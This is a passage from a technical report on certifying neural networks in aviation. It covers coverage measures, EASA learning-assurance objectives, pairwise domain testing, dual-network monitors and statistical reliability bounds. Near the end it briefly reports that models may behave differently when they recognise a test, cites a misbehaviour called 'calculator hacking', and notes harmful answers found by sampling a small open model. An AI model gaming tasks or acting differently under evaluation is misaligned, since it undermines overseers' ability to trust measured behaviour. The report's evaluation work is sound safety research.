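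Chen and colleagues then compared test sets of equal size. Their 29 cases covered nine combinations of network and data, including road images and spoken words, and several ways of making adversarial inputs. In each case they assembled 500 test sets with different shares of adversarial inputs and checked whether sets with a larger share had higher coverage. For k-multisection coverage, the correlation was at least moderately positive in one case, weakly positive in six, not significant in nine and negative in thirteen. Strong neuron activation coverage did best of the five structural measures they compared, with a correlation that was at least moderately positive in five cases and negative in only three.

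Their explanation is that adversarial inputs are spread through the same regions of activity as ordinary ones, so counting regions cannot separate the two. However, one attack produced clearly stronger correlations for the boundary measures. Unlike the three other attacks on pictures, it does not try to keep the change small, so its inputs are further from ordinary ones and more often push units outside their training range.

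Likelihood-based surprise coverage looked much better. It correlated at least moderately with the share of adversarial inputs for five of the nine combinations, reaching 0.99 for two networks that steer cars. But the result was sensitive to where the measure's upper limit was set. When Chen and colleagues lowered the limit to exclude the most surprising tenth of inputs, the correlation for one object-recognition network went from 0.71 to −0.86. They found no guidance on how to set the limit, so two testers could reach opposite conclusions about the same tests. On ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, the measure had little or no correlation even before the change.

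Sign-sign coverage was too slow for the main comparison because a tool has to compare the units' signs for every pair of tests, which means about 12.5 million pairs for 5,000 tests. Ren and colleagues left it out of their study of language models for the same reason. As a result, sign-sign coverage has the least evidence on large networks, although it is the measure most like MC/DC.

Yiqun Chen, Gopinath and colleagues objected to fixing the number of tests when comparing coverage in ordinary software, because they considered such comparisons unrealistic. The objection has less force here, because a developer who wants credit for a coverage percentage has to show that it measures something the number of tests does not. The 5,000 ordinary pictures show how easily running more tests can raise coverage.

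### Coverage and robustness

A network is robust if small changes to an input do not change its answer. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether coverage helps to identify or produce robust networks. They trained 25 networks to recognise digits or objects, attacked each in three ways, and retrained it separately on the adversarial inputs from each attack, which gave them 100 networks including the originals. The work took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

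They first measured each network's coverage with the standard tests for its task. Their robustness measures included the CLEVER score, which estimates how far an input must move before the answer changes. Networks with higher neuron coverage tended to have slightly lower CLEVER scores, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.29. Strong neuron activation coverage had a weak positive correlation with the score on the object pictures and none on the digits.

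The comparison is limited because coverage is supposed to measure the quality of a set of tests, and here the tests were the same while the networks differed. A network may have more active units because of its design, however good or bad the tests are, and the correlations sometimes changed direction between families of network. The study does rule out using a network's high coverage on standard tests as a sign that the network is robust.

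The second experiment is closer to what a developer would do. Dong and colleagues added inputs that raise coverage to the training data and retrained the network, which should improve it. They found no positive correlation between the rise in coverage and the change in robustness for any measure. For top-k coverage on the object pictures, the correlation with the CLEVER score was negative.

They suggest that the difference from ordinary software is in how faults are repaired. When a test exposes a bug in a program, the programmer changes only the faulty lines, but retraining a network can alter every weight, so the result may in effect be a new network. Coverage and test results from the old network do not automatically apply to the new one, so the developer has to collect them again for certification.

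### Language models

Nearly all of this work was on images. In 2026, Ren and colleagues published what they describe as the first study of these measures on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They used models with up to 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and trained them further for tasks such as sorting news articles and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing.

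A transformer splits a text into short pieces called tokens, and each unit has a separate output for every token. Ren and colleagues averaged these outputs over the whole text before measuring coverage. This keeps the computation manageable, but a unit that responds strongly to one word in a long text can have a low average and look inactive.

Their main experiment separates novelty from error more cleanly than the earlier ones. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each. One copy had a small change that left the model's answer the same, such as "How" becoming "Htow". The other had a similar change that made the answer wrong, such as "medicine" becoming "medicwne". They then added each set of copies separately to the original texts and compared how much coverage rose.

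The two rises were almost identical. For models built like Llama-2, the harmless copies raised boundary coverage by 21.6 percentage points and the error-causing copies by 22.1. Across all measures and types of model, the paper states the average advantage of the error-causing copies as 0.32%, although the calculation in its results section gives 0.28%. The difference was statistically significant for most measures, though not for NLC and NLC+, so coverage does respond to errors. But the response is so small that a tester who sees coverage rise learns almost nothing about whether the new tests make the model fail.

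Coverage did somewhat better as a guide for generating tests. Ren and colleagues made 10,000 altered versions of 1,000 texts, using changes such as replacing a word with a synonym. In the guided runs, a program kept any version that raised coverage and altered it further.

| Guidance | Adversarial texts out of 10,000 | Extra time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (random changes) | 1,589 | |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
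| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| All three together | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

With all three measures, the share of adversarial texts rose from 15.89% to 20.45%. That gain of 4.56 percentage points means almost 29% more failures from the same number of texts. (The paper's introduction gives the gain as 3.35%, which does not match these figures.) Neuron coverage alone contributed almost nothing to the gain.

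The comparison fixes the number of texts but not the computing time. The study does not report how many failures random changes would have found in the additional 265 seconds, which a tester with a fixed budget would want to know. On translation and summarising, the combined guidance took 7,702 seconds. It worsened the outputs more than random changes did, lowering a standard score for their similarity to reference texts by 10.65%, compared with 7.11%.

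### Variety, and the dispute over adversarial inputs

The best argument for these measures is that they can reflect how varied the tests are. Sun and colleagues began with test pictures of only 0s, then used 0s and 1s, and so on up to all ten digits. Sign-sign coverage rose roughly in a straight line with the number of digits. They argue that it can therefore stand in for how much of the network's intended job the tests have tried, assuming that each digit represents a similar share of that job.

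Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. They compared 5,000 varied texts with sets made by repeatedly rewording a small number of texts. A good measure should score the varied set highest, then a larger set of rewordings, then a set of rewordings of the original size. This order held in 26 of 33 combinations of model and measure for classification tasks, and in 18 of 22 for translation and summarising. Most of the exceptions involved NLC, NLC+ or a neuron coverage threshold so low that even the repetitive sets scored close to 100%.

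Ren and colleagues also tested how balance between categories affects coverage. With 2,500 texts from one category, boundary coverage on Llama-2 was 31.3%. Adding another 2,500 from the same category raised it only to 32.7%, while adding 2,500 from a different category raised it to 45.0%. The expected order held in 30 of 33 combinations. They suggest using coverage to choose which texts people should label when there is only money to label a few. This is sensible because coverage can be measured before the texts have category labels.

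A defender of the measures can also argue that the negative studies looked for the wrong kind of failure. Sun and colleagues accept that tests focused on adversarial inputs are poor at assessing what a network is meant to do. If such inputs lie all around ordinary ones, as Chen and colleagues believe, there is no reason to expect a measure of variety to pick them out. The failures that worry aircraft certifiers are also different. Cofer's collision-avoidance network, for example, failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft even though nobody had manipulated the input.

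The argument has some merit, but it also removes much of the original evidence for the measures, because their inventors used adversarial inputs to show that they worked. Chen and colleagues also ran their comparison with every input that a network got wrong, including ordinary ones, and the structural measures again generally showed at most a weak correlation. None of these studies tested the measures against faults like the sensor component's, where the network's output violates a written requirement.

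Even as a check on variety, coverage is most useful when someone can interpret the gaps. Suppose a tester runs a thousand tests on the two-unit network and the first sensor happens to read higher in all of them. Neuron coverage is 50% because the second unit never activates. The tester can tell that the tests are missing cases where the second sensor reads higher, because the second unit's sum is x2 − x1 and the requirement covers differences in both directions.

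In a large network, the tester usually does not know what an idle unit does. As with unrun code, a test or a requirement may be missing, but the unit may also correspond to nothing a person would recognise, which is one reason some researchers now count learned features instead of units. Until someone can say what the unit does, the tester can close the coverage gap only by searching for an input that activates it. DO-178C does not allow developers to close gaps this way, even in ordinary code.

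## Covering the conditions the system will operate in

EASA asks developers to measure test coverage against the conditions the system will meet in service. A gap such as having no test pictures with fog is then obvious. Coverage can also be measured by which of the network's units the tests activate, but the tester usually can't tell from an idle unit in a large network which situation the tests have left out.

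For the sensor component, the operating conditions are the readings the two sensors can produce. Suppose each sensor can read from 0 to 5, and a tester divides both ranges into five equal bands, giving 25 combinations. The original recordings, with readings between 0 and 1, cover only one of them. A tester working through the other 24 will soon try a reading near 5 with one near 0. The two-unit network will then output almost 5, although the requirement allows at most 2, so the tester will find the fault without looking inside the network.

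The result depends on how the tester sets the bands. If the first reading is between 2 and 3 and the second is between 0 and 1, the gap can be anything from 1 to 3. Readings of 2.1 and 0.9 cover that combination and pass, although 2.9 and 0.1 would fail. The stated sensor range matters even more. If the tester had given it as 0 to 1, the recordings would have covered the whole domain and the fault would have stayed hidden.

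### From a list of conditions to a set of tests

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA sets out learning assurance as a series of numbered objectives. These are the ones that concern the operating domain:

| Step | Objective | What the developer must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List the conditions | DA-03 | Define the parameters of the domain and their ranges |
| Write data requirements | DA-04 | State how complete, accurate and independent the data must be |
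| Divide the data | DM-06 | Keep separate sets for training, validation and testing |
| Check the data | DM-07 | Verify the data against those requirements |
| Test the required behaviour | LM-10 | Run requirements-based tests on the trained model |
| Test stability | LM-12 | Check the effect of small disturbances, such as sensor noise, across the whole domain |
| Test robustness | LM-13 | Try adverse conditions, inputs outside the domain and inputs chosen to mislead the model |
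| Recheck the domain and data | DM-08 | Reassess the domain and confirm that the test set covers all of it |
| Confirm that testing is complete | LM-16, IMP-12 | Review the tests and results, and confirm that they cover every requirement and all pairs of domain parameters |

The developer starts with the conditions the whole system will operate in, such as weather and geography, then refines them for the neural network. The refined list can include parameters that matter only to the network, such as the blur that vibration causes in camera images. A parameter's range may be narrower for the network than for the whole system if the network performs well only in part of that range. The range may also depend on the value of another parameter.

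EASA uses "operational design domain" only for this refined list. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) points out that car engineers use the term for the operating conditions of the whole system, so its meaning can differ between safety documents.

Data requirements turn the list into something a developer can collect. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, in *Runway Sign Classifier*, wrote them for a network that finds airport signs in pictures from a camera on a taxiing aircraft:

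| Parameter | Values the data must include |
| --- | --- |
| Airport | San Francisco, Boston, San Diego |
| Weather | fair, rain, snow, fog |
| Time of day | dawn, morning, afternoon, dusk |
| Distance to the sign | 10–12, 12–14 and 14–16 metres |
| Camera height | 1.0–1.3, 1.3–1.6 and 1.6–1.9 metres |
| Sideways offset from the sign | 0–0.7, 0.7–1.4 and 1.4–2 metres |

These values can combine in 1,296 ways, but the requirements only call for each value to appear somewhere in the data, so four well-chosen pictures could satisfy all of them. The researchers tagged every picture with the requirements it meets and used a tool to chart the number of pictures per requirement. Because such a chart counts each requirement separately, it can show that no pictures contain snow, but not that every snowy picture was taken at dawn.

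### Checking the data

The developer uses the training set to adjust the weights, the validation set to compare versions of the network, and the test set to judge the result. For safety-related systems, EASA wants the test set to share no data points with the other two. It also prefers real test data, with simulated data added where necessary, for example at the limits of what an aircraft can do.

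Keeping the test set independent is hard because developers learn from it. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel's *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* describes an earlier version of the sign reader, built for level D. The researchers made 500 pictures with a flight simulator and set aside 30% for testing. At first the network did worse on the test pictures than on the validation pictures. They examined the failures, corrected the data and retrained the network until it passed. They then added 50 real pictures from videos of taxiing aircraft, and average precision on the combined test set exceeded 99%, above the required 95%.

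EASA warns that changing the data or the training after a test may invalidate the test set, in which case the developer would need a new one. Unless the final round used new simulator pictures, the 99% partly reflects how well the researchers fixed failures they already knew about.

EASA also requires each data set to be complete, with examples from every part of the domain, and representative, with conditions in the proportions in which they occur. These aims can conflict. If an airport has fog 1% of the time, a representative set of 500 pictures has about five foggy ones, too few to judge the network in fog. Equal numbers of fair, rainy, snowy and foggy pictures would solve that problem, but the overall score would no longer predict how often the network errs in service. A developer can report a score for each condition and weight the scores by how common the conditions are.

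A developer can check completeness by dividing the domain into cells, as in the sensor example, and counting the data points in each. They can check representativeness by using standard statistical tests to compare the distribution of a simple parameter, such as altitude, with the expected one. These checks are harder for images, because nobody can list every possible background.

A two-year research project for EASA used aviation data to test many methods of assessing whether a dataset is complete and representative. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) identified more than 15 factors that affect these properties, but none of the methods tested could isolate even some of them. Experts had to interpret the results of every method carefully, and the experiments on speech data produced nothing useful. A reviewer should therefore expect an argument, supported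 by measurements, that the data are complete, but no single score that proves it.

### Edge cases and inputs outside the domain

LM-12 and LM-13 require the developer to test rare or extreme conditions (edge cases) and combinations of them (corner cases), as well as ordinary conditions. LM-13 also requires tests with inputs from outside the domain and "adversarial" tests, which EASA describes as cases that do not come from the requirements but may still affect the expected behaviour. This goes beyond DO-178C, which requires every test to trace back to a requirement.

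The developer has to decide what counts as a correct response to an input outside the domain. In the level D study, Dmitriev and colleagues used pictures with poor light or visibility, and pictures of objects other than signs that had writing on them. If a picture contained a sign, the network passed by finding it correctly or by reporting nothing. Accepting no report is reasonable for an advisory system, since the pilot can still look out of the window. But a network that never reported anything would score 100% on these tests, so they are informative only when combined with the tests in normal conditions.

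### Coverage of all pairs

EASA calls the last stage "verification of verification". It serves the same purpose as structural coverage analysis under DO-178C. EASA expects the result, together with explanations of how the model works, to support confidence that the model has no unintended behaviour. LM-16 applies to the trained model, and IMP-12 applies to the learned component as built for the aircraft.

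Both call for evaluating performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". In software testing, pairwise coverage usually means that every value of each parameter is tested at least once with every value of every other parameter.

A simplified sign reader might have a domain with five parameters (weather, time of day, airport, distance and sideways offset), each with four values. This gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. There are 10 ways to choose two parameters, and each choice gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so there are 160 pairs.

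One test covers 10 pairs, so the tester needs at least 16 tests. The grid below achieves this minimum. Each cell is one test, and its three digits give the airport, the distance band and the offset band, each numbered from 1 to 4.

| | Dawn | Morning | Afternoon | Dusk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair | 1-1-1 | 2-3-4 | 3-4-2 | 4-2-3 |
| Rain | 2-2-2 | 1-4-3 | 4-3-1 | 3-1-4 |
| Snow | 3-3-3 | 4-1-2 | 1-2-4 | 2-4-1 |
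| Fog | 4-4-4 | 3-2-1 | 2-1-3 | 1-3-2 |

If the network always fails in fog at dusk, the bottom-right test will detect the fault. But that is the only test in fog at dusk, and it uses distance band 3. If the network fails only in fog at dusk with the sign in band 4, the furthest band, it will pass all 16 tests. Such a fault is plausible because fog blurs the sign, dusk darkens it and distance makes it small.

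There are 640 triples of values like "fog, dusk, band 4". Each of the grid's 16 tests covers 10 triples and no triple occurs twice, so together they cover 160, or 25%. A tester could cover every triple with 64 well-chosen tests, but those tests would cover only 25% of the 1,280 sets of four values. MC/DC involves a similar compromise, which is why the cockpit alarm's four tests missed the misplaced brackets.

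Pairwise coverage requires only one picture for each pair of conditions, such as fog and dusk. A network that misreads 30% of signs in fog at dusk has a 70% chance of passing a single test in those conditions. The coverage shows a reviewer which pairs the developer has tested, but estimating how often the network fails under each pair takes many more pictures.

### When a parameter is not on the list

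Airport signs have lamps inside them. Suppose the network misreads signs when the lamps are on, but the simulator always draws the signs unlit. The developer could test all 1,024 combinations, and every test would pass. The coverage report would show 100% of pairs and 100% of triples, although the network would fail in every one of those conditions with the lamps on.

Real pictures offer some protection because they vary in ways nobody has listed. A few would probably show lit signs, and an engineer investigating the failures might notice what they had in common. In a simulator, anything the developers did not think to vary stays the same in every picture.

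*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework* considers a domain complete only if it leaves out no attribute that matters for safety. No calculation can establish this, so EASA relies on experts to review the list of attributes, and DM-08 requires the developer to reassess it at the end. The paper proposes a method for drawing up the list, starting from the scenery, the environment and moving objects. For an aircraft collision-avoidance system, this method produced a more detailed domain than others had defined for the same use. Competent teams can therefore disagree about what belongs on the list, and a reviewer can learn something by asking a second team to write one independently.

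A listed parameter can also be missing values. The sign reader's data requirements include dawn and dusk but not night. They cover distances from 10 to 16 metres, but the system requirements, which Dmitriev and colleagues carried over from the level D study, call for the network to recognise signs up to 75 metres away. The researchers had chosen the figures in the system requirements arbitrarily for a demonstration. In a real project, such a mismatch would leave most of the required range untested even though the chart of data requirements looked complete.

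### The cruise-level network

Missing parameters are less of a danger for Recommended Cruise Level, the Collins Aerospace network that suggests altitudes to pilots. It responds only to a few numerical inputs, so if the developer lists them all, no hidden condition can change the output. Its advice could still be poor because the inputs leave something out, but a conventional program with the same inputs would have the same problem. The sign reader, by contrast, receives pictures of 128 by 128 pixels in three colours, or 49,152 numbers, and six named parameters describe very little of how those numbers can vary.

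Collins and the FAA recorded their agreed method of compliance in an issue paper, which the FAA and an applicant use to settle a certification question that existing guidance does not answer. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agreement covers several FAA technical standard orders, which set minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment. The FAA did not relax the level of assurance even though the network was only one part of a larger piece of software.

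Bezzecchi and colleagues list the kinds of evidence Collins supplied but don't say how much of each was enough, so another company could not simply copy the argument. The case also leaves this section's main question open, because Level D requires no structural coverage and Collins therefore did not have to persuade the FAA to accept coverage of the operating domain in its place.

### Two networks that check each other

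Dmitriev and colleagues faced that question in the later runway-sign study because level C requires statement coverage. The level C version warns the crew or applies the brakes if, for example, the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission. They concluded that no available coverage measure was meaningful for their network, and they added a second network and a monitor that compares the two.

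The researchers made the two networks as different as they could, giving one a 19-layer core and the other a 50-layer core. Different people built them in different programming languages and trained them on pictures from different flight simulators. If the networks' outputs give different types for a sign, or positions in the picture that are too far apart, the monitor marks the output as invalid. The researchers argue that each network then needs only level D assurance, while the whole system reaches level C.

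To compare positions, the monitor takes the rectangle that each network draws around the sign and calculates:

overlap score = area covered by both rectangles / area covered by either rectangle

Identical rectangles score 1 and separate ones score 0. The average on the test pictures was 0.66. (The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.54, which cannot be right, because scores between 0 and 1 with that average cannot have a standard deviation above 0.47.) The researchers set the limit at 0.32 to meet an availability target, so that the system would give an answer more than 95% of the time. This limit is loose, because two rectangles of the same size still count as agreeing, with a score of 0.33, when one is shifted sideways by half its width. The study does not measure how many wrong answers the monitor would stop.

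The argument for using two networks assumes that they fail independently. If each were wrong on 1% of pictures, independently of the other, both would be wrong on only one picture in 10,000. But both sets of training pictures follow the same data requirements. If those requirements leave out night or lit signs, neither network is trained on them, and both may fail on the same pictures. A second network can protect against a mistake in training the first, but it offers little protection when the requirements omit an operating condition.

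The researchers examined 23 additional objectives for level C. They met 14 directly and four by testing the network model instead of the final code. They justified the other five, which include statement coverage and tracing the design back to the requirements, by pointing to the two-network design. The case for certification therefore depends on the monitor at the points where a network differs most from ordinary software.

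A European applicant could not rely on this argument. EASA's concept paper says developers should not lower the assurance level of items inside a learned component, at least until there is more experience with the technology.

### European process and American evidence

EASA began by writing general guidance and expects developers to follow a controlled process from the first list of conditions to the installed system. The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects such as Collins's. It is concerned that the planned industry standard, ED-324, focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the model they deliver. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics and show that the finished system meets them.

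| Characteristic | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Precision | How closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data |
| Behaviour | What the model outputs inside its operating domain and outside it |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model is in use |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes |
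| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid input values |

The two-unit network would do well on most of these if the evidence came from the original recordings. Its precision is perfect, its measured error is zero, and small changes in the readings cause only small changes in the output. But it would do poorly on data completeness, because the recordings stop at 1 and the sensors can read up to 5.

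The FAA has good reason to look at the finished model, because a team can follow every step and still deliver a faulty network. But tests of the finished model can only sample a large domain. A reviewer's view of the untested part depends on evidence about process, namely how the developers chose the conditions and collected the data. The two approaches overlap considerably. EASA's objectives include many tests of the finished model, and the FAA's idea of data completeness is close to EASA's idea of domain coverage.

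### Where the rules stand

ED-324, which SAE International will publish as ARP6983, should give both regulators a common standard, but it is still a draft. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the group writing it, gives a target date of 31 December 2026 and lists the group's next meeting for 7 December. An earlier presentation to the FAA, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target of June 2026 and reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot.

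The first issue of the standard will stop at level C and cover only models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze. It will leave out security and human factors. The group plans to publish supporting information and worked cases in June 2027, so the first users may have to work without them.

The European rules are also incomplete. EASA's proposal of November 2025, NPA 2025-07, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's provisions on high-risk systems. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. EASA (2026) listed the first proposal but not a second in a summary of its AI work for a September 2026 conference.

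EASA released a proposed third issue of its concept paper in June 2026. According to the EASA (2026) announcement, the new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and systems that operate with the human user remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August. Until the rules are final, the 2024 paper remains a guide to what EASA expects, but following it does not guarantee approval.

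In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a supplement to ISO 26262 on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. The car industry also has standard lists of operating conditions, which developers can use as a starting point for their own lists. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework* describes a single list as unrealistic for aviation because its uses of AI differ too much, so developers on each aviation project still have to decide which conditions matter.

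## How many tests a reliability claim needs

If a network misreads 30% of signs in fog at dusk, it has a 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 chance of passing two tests in those conditions, but only about a 0.04 chance of passing nine. A reviewer who sees a network pass all nine can therefore reject a failure rate of 30% with some confidence.

The same reasoning works for any number of tests. If a system fails on a share p of its uses, n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound on the failure rate:

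p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large

A tester who runs n tests and sees no failures can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below this bound. The 95% describes the method, meaning that whatever the true failure rate, a tester who works this way will set the bound too low at most 5% of the time.

| Tests, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with ten million uses |
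| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

The true failure rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but the tests cannot establish that. A single failure among 30,000 tests raises the bound to about 1 in 6,300.

### Why testing cannot reach the strictest targets

For a system that runs continuously, engineers state the failure rate per hour. The calculation is almost the same, with about 3 divided by the target rate giving the required number of failure-free hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) quotes the usual target for airliners as less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing this by testing would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years.

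The target is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. They think it is unreasonable that the target officially excludes software faults when engineers quantify other risks.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The average wait for its first failure would be 1.14 million years, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Faster testing can solve the problem for a system that rarely receives an input. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the wait falls to 1.32 years. But a flight control system takes at least ten inputs a second, so three billion hours of operation amount to about 100 trillion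 tests. Even if modern computers could run them all, someone would have to supply realistic inputs and check the outputs.

Having several versions of a program check each other doesn't help much either because, like the two runway-sign networks, they may fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed together much more often than independence would predict. The developer therefore has to measure how often versions fail together, which can take as long as testing a single system to the same target. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

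### What a clean run assumes

The bound applies only if the tests match real use, including how often each condition occurs. Suppose the two-unit sensor network passes 30,000 tests on readings between 0 and 1, which gives a bound of 1 failure in 10,000. If a faulty sensor then produces gaps above 2 on 1% of readings in service, the network fails on that 1%, which is a hundred times the bound. A complete description of the operating domain would include those readings, but the tester must also know how common they are.

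Language models can have equally narrow faults. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) varied the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems. On one problem about juggling balls, 82% of a small open model's failures came when a particular fraction was 2/7. The model's failure rate on this problem therefore depends on how often users enter 2/7.

The tests must also be independent. A tester who takes 30,000 video frames from 100 taxiing runs has closer to 100 independent tests, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. With 100 tests, the bound is 3%. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a common reason for assuming independence, that the software's memory is effectively reset between uses. This is false within a long conversation, where a mistake in one reply becomes part of the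 input to the next.

Someone also has to recognise each failure. If a judge detects only half of them, 30,000 tests with no detected failures support a bound of 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. For language models, the judge is often another model, which can miss harmful answers or flag harmless ones. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When they took only the model's single most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% produced at least one harmful answer. One answer therefore reveals little about a request, but the 74% depends heavily on the automated judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would cause 63% of requests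 to have at least one flagged answer.

### Reused tests and retrained networks

Finally, the tests must be run on the version that the developer releases. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repair seems to be a long run without failures. Earlier results can still provide some evidence if a programmer has changed two lines and can show what those lines affect. But a retrained network is in effect a new one, so the developer has to restart the count of tests from zero.

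The new count also has to come from new tests. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a network, each with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and runs 30,000 tests on each. Each version has a 5% chance of passing all its tests. If the versions fail independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes them all. The team may then release that version and claim its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

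If the team fixes the 20 versions in advance, it can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% error among them. The bound then becomes about 6/n, so each version needs about 60,000 tests. If developers instead retrain the network to remove the failures they find, as the runway-sign reader's developers did, no such simple correction works and they need fresh tests.

### Combining tests with earlier evidence

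Bayesian methods begin with a belief about the failure rate and update it with test results. Littlewood and Strigini show that if the reviewer begins with almost no information, a system that has run for t hours without failure has a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of running for 10,000 more without failure is only 1 in 11.

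A stronger initial belief in the system's reliability gives a better result, but that result then comes mostly from the belief rather than the testing. If a reviewer already expects a median time to failure of a million hours, 1,000 hours of testing without a failure barely change that figure.

Conservative Bayesian methods require only a limited statement of belief from the reviewer and assume the worst about everything else. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues for treating confidence in safety claims formally, because experts can rarely be certain of them.

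Suppose a reviewer believes with confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to show that it is at most a less strict target p. In the worst case, a good system has a failure rate of exactly ε and a bad one has a rate just above p, where it is most likely to pass the tests undetected. After n clean tests, the reviewer's confidence that the system meets the target is at least:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

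If the reviewer starts out 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in a million, about 7,500 tests without a failure give 95% confidence that it is at most 1 in 10,000. That is a quarter of the 30,000 tests needed without prior evidence. If the reviewer starts out only 50% confident, it takes about 29,700 tests, so the prior evidence barely reduces the number of tests needed.

The initial 90% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded on all of n similar projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance of success on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%. But each of those ten systems would need its own evidence of a failure rate below one in a million, which by testing alone would take three million uses without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini also know of no convincing way to measure whether two software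 projects are similar enough to compare.

### What a generalisation bound promises

Some mathematical results limit a network's failure rate using its performance on the training data, without a separate test set. The difficulty is that training chose the network because it did well on those examples. A generalisation bound allows for this by considering how many other networks training could have chosen. In one simple version, if M different networks are possible and there are n independent training examples, then with 95% confidence:

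true failure rate ≤ training failure rate + √[(ln M + ln 20) / 2n]

The two-unit network has six weights. If each takes one of 256 values, there are 256⁶ possible networks, and with 10,000 examples the added term is 4.3 percentage points. For a network with a million such weights and a million examples, the term is 166 percentage points, which makes the bound useless because a failure rate can't exceed 100%. By comparison, if a network of any size passes all of 10,000 tests on fresh data, the bound on its failure rate is 0.03%.

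Researchers have devised tighter bounds. The MLEAP Consortium tried several on aviation tasks, including speech recognition for air traffic control and collision avoidance for drones. According to EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, the bounds gave precise results for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones. The consortium also warned that some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with how well networks perform on new data.

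All these bounds rely on assumptions about the data, usually that the training examples come from the same conditions as real use. A small bound for the sensor network would therefore not protect against its missing cap, because its training readings stopped at 1.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers of language models can draw tests from real use if they have records of it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying information, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counts the replies that show each kind of misbehaviour. Because the conversations are real, the model is less likely to recognise that it is being tested.

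Using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, one study compared predicted rates with those measured after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was for a behaviour called calculator hacking, with a predicted rate of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and a measured rate of 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live product, such as the tools available to the model, rather than from changes in what users asked.

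Overall, the method was no more accurate than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one. For behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, its prediction was the more accurate one in 8 of 11 cases. These changes are the most important to catch before release, but the developer does not know in advance which behaviours will change this much.

### Testing where failures are likely

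Measuring a failure rate by replaying random conversations takes many tests when failures are rare. Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about ten million tests.

They reduce this number by importance sampling, which means testing failure-prone inputs more often and correcting for it afterwards. If 2/7 appears in 1% of real problems but in half of the tests, each failure on it counts as a fiftieth of a failure. In their best case, this cut the number of model runs by a factor of 156. But the method needs some failures to identify which inputs are failure-prone, so it helps least when every test has passed. The researchers left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures.

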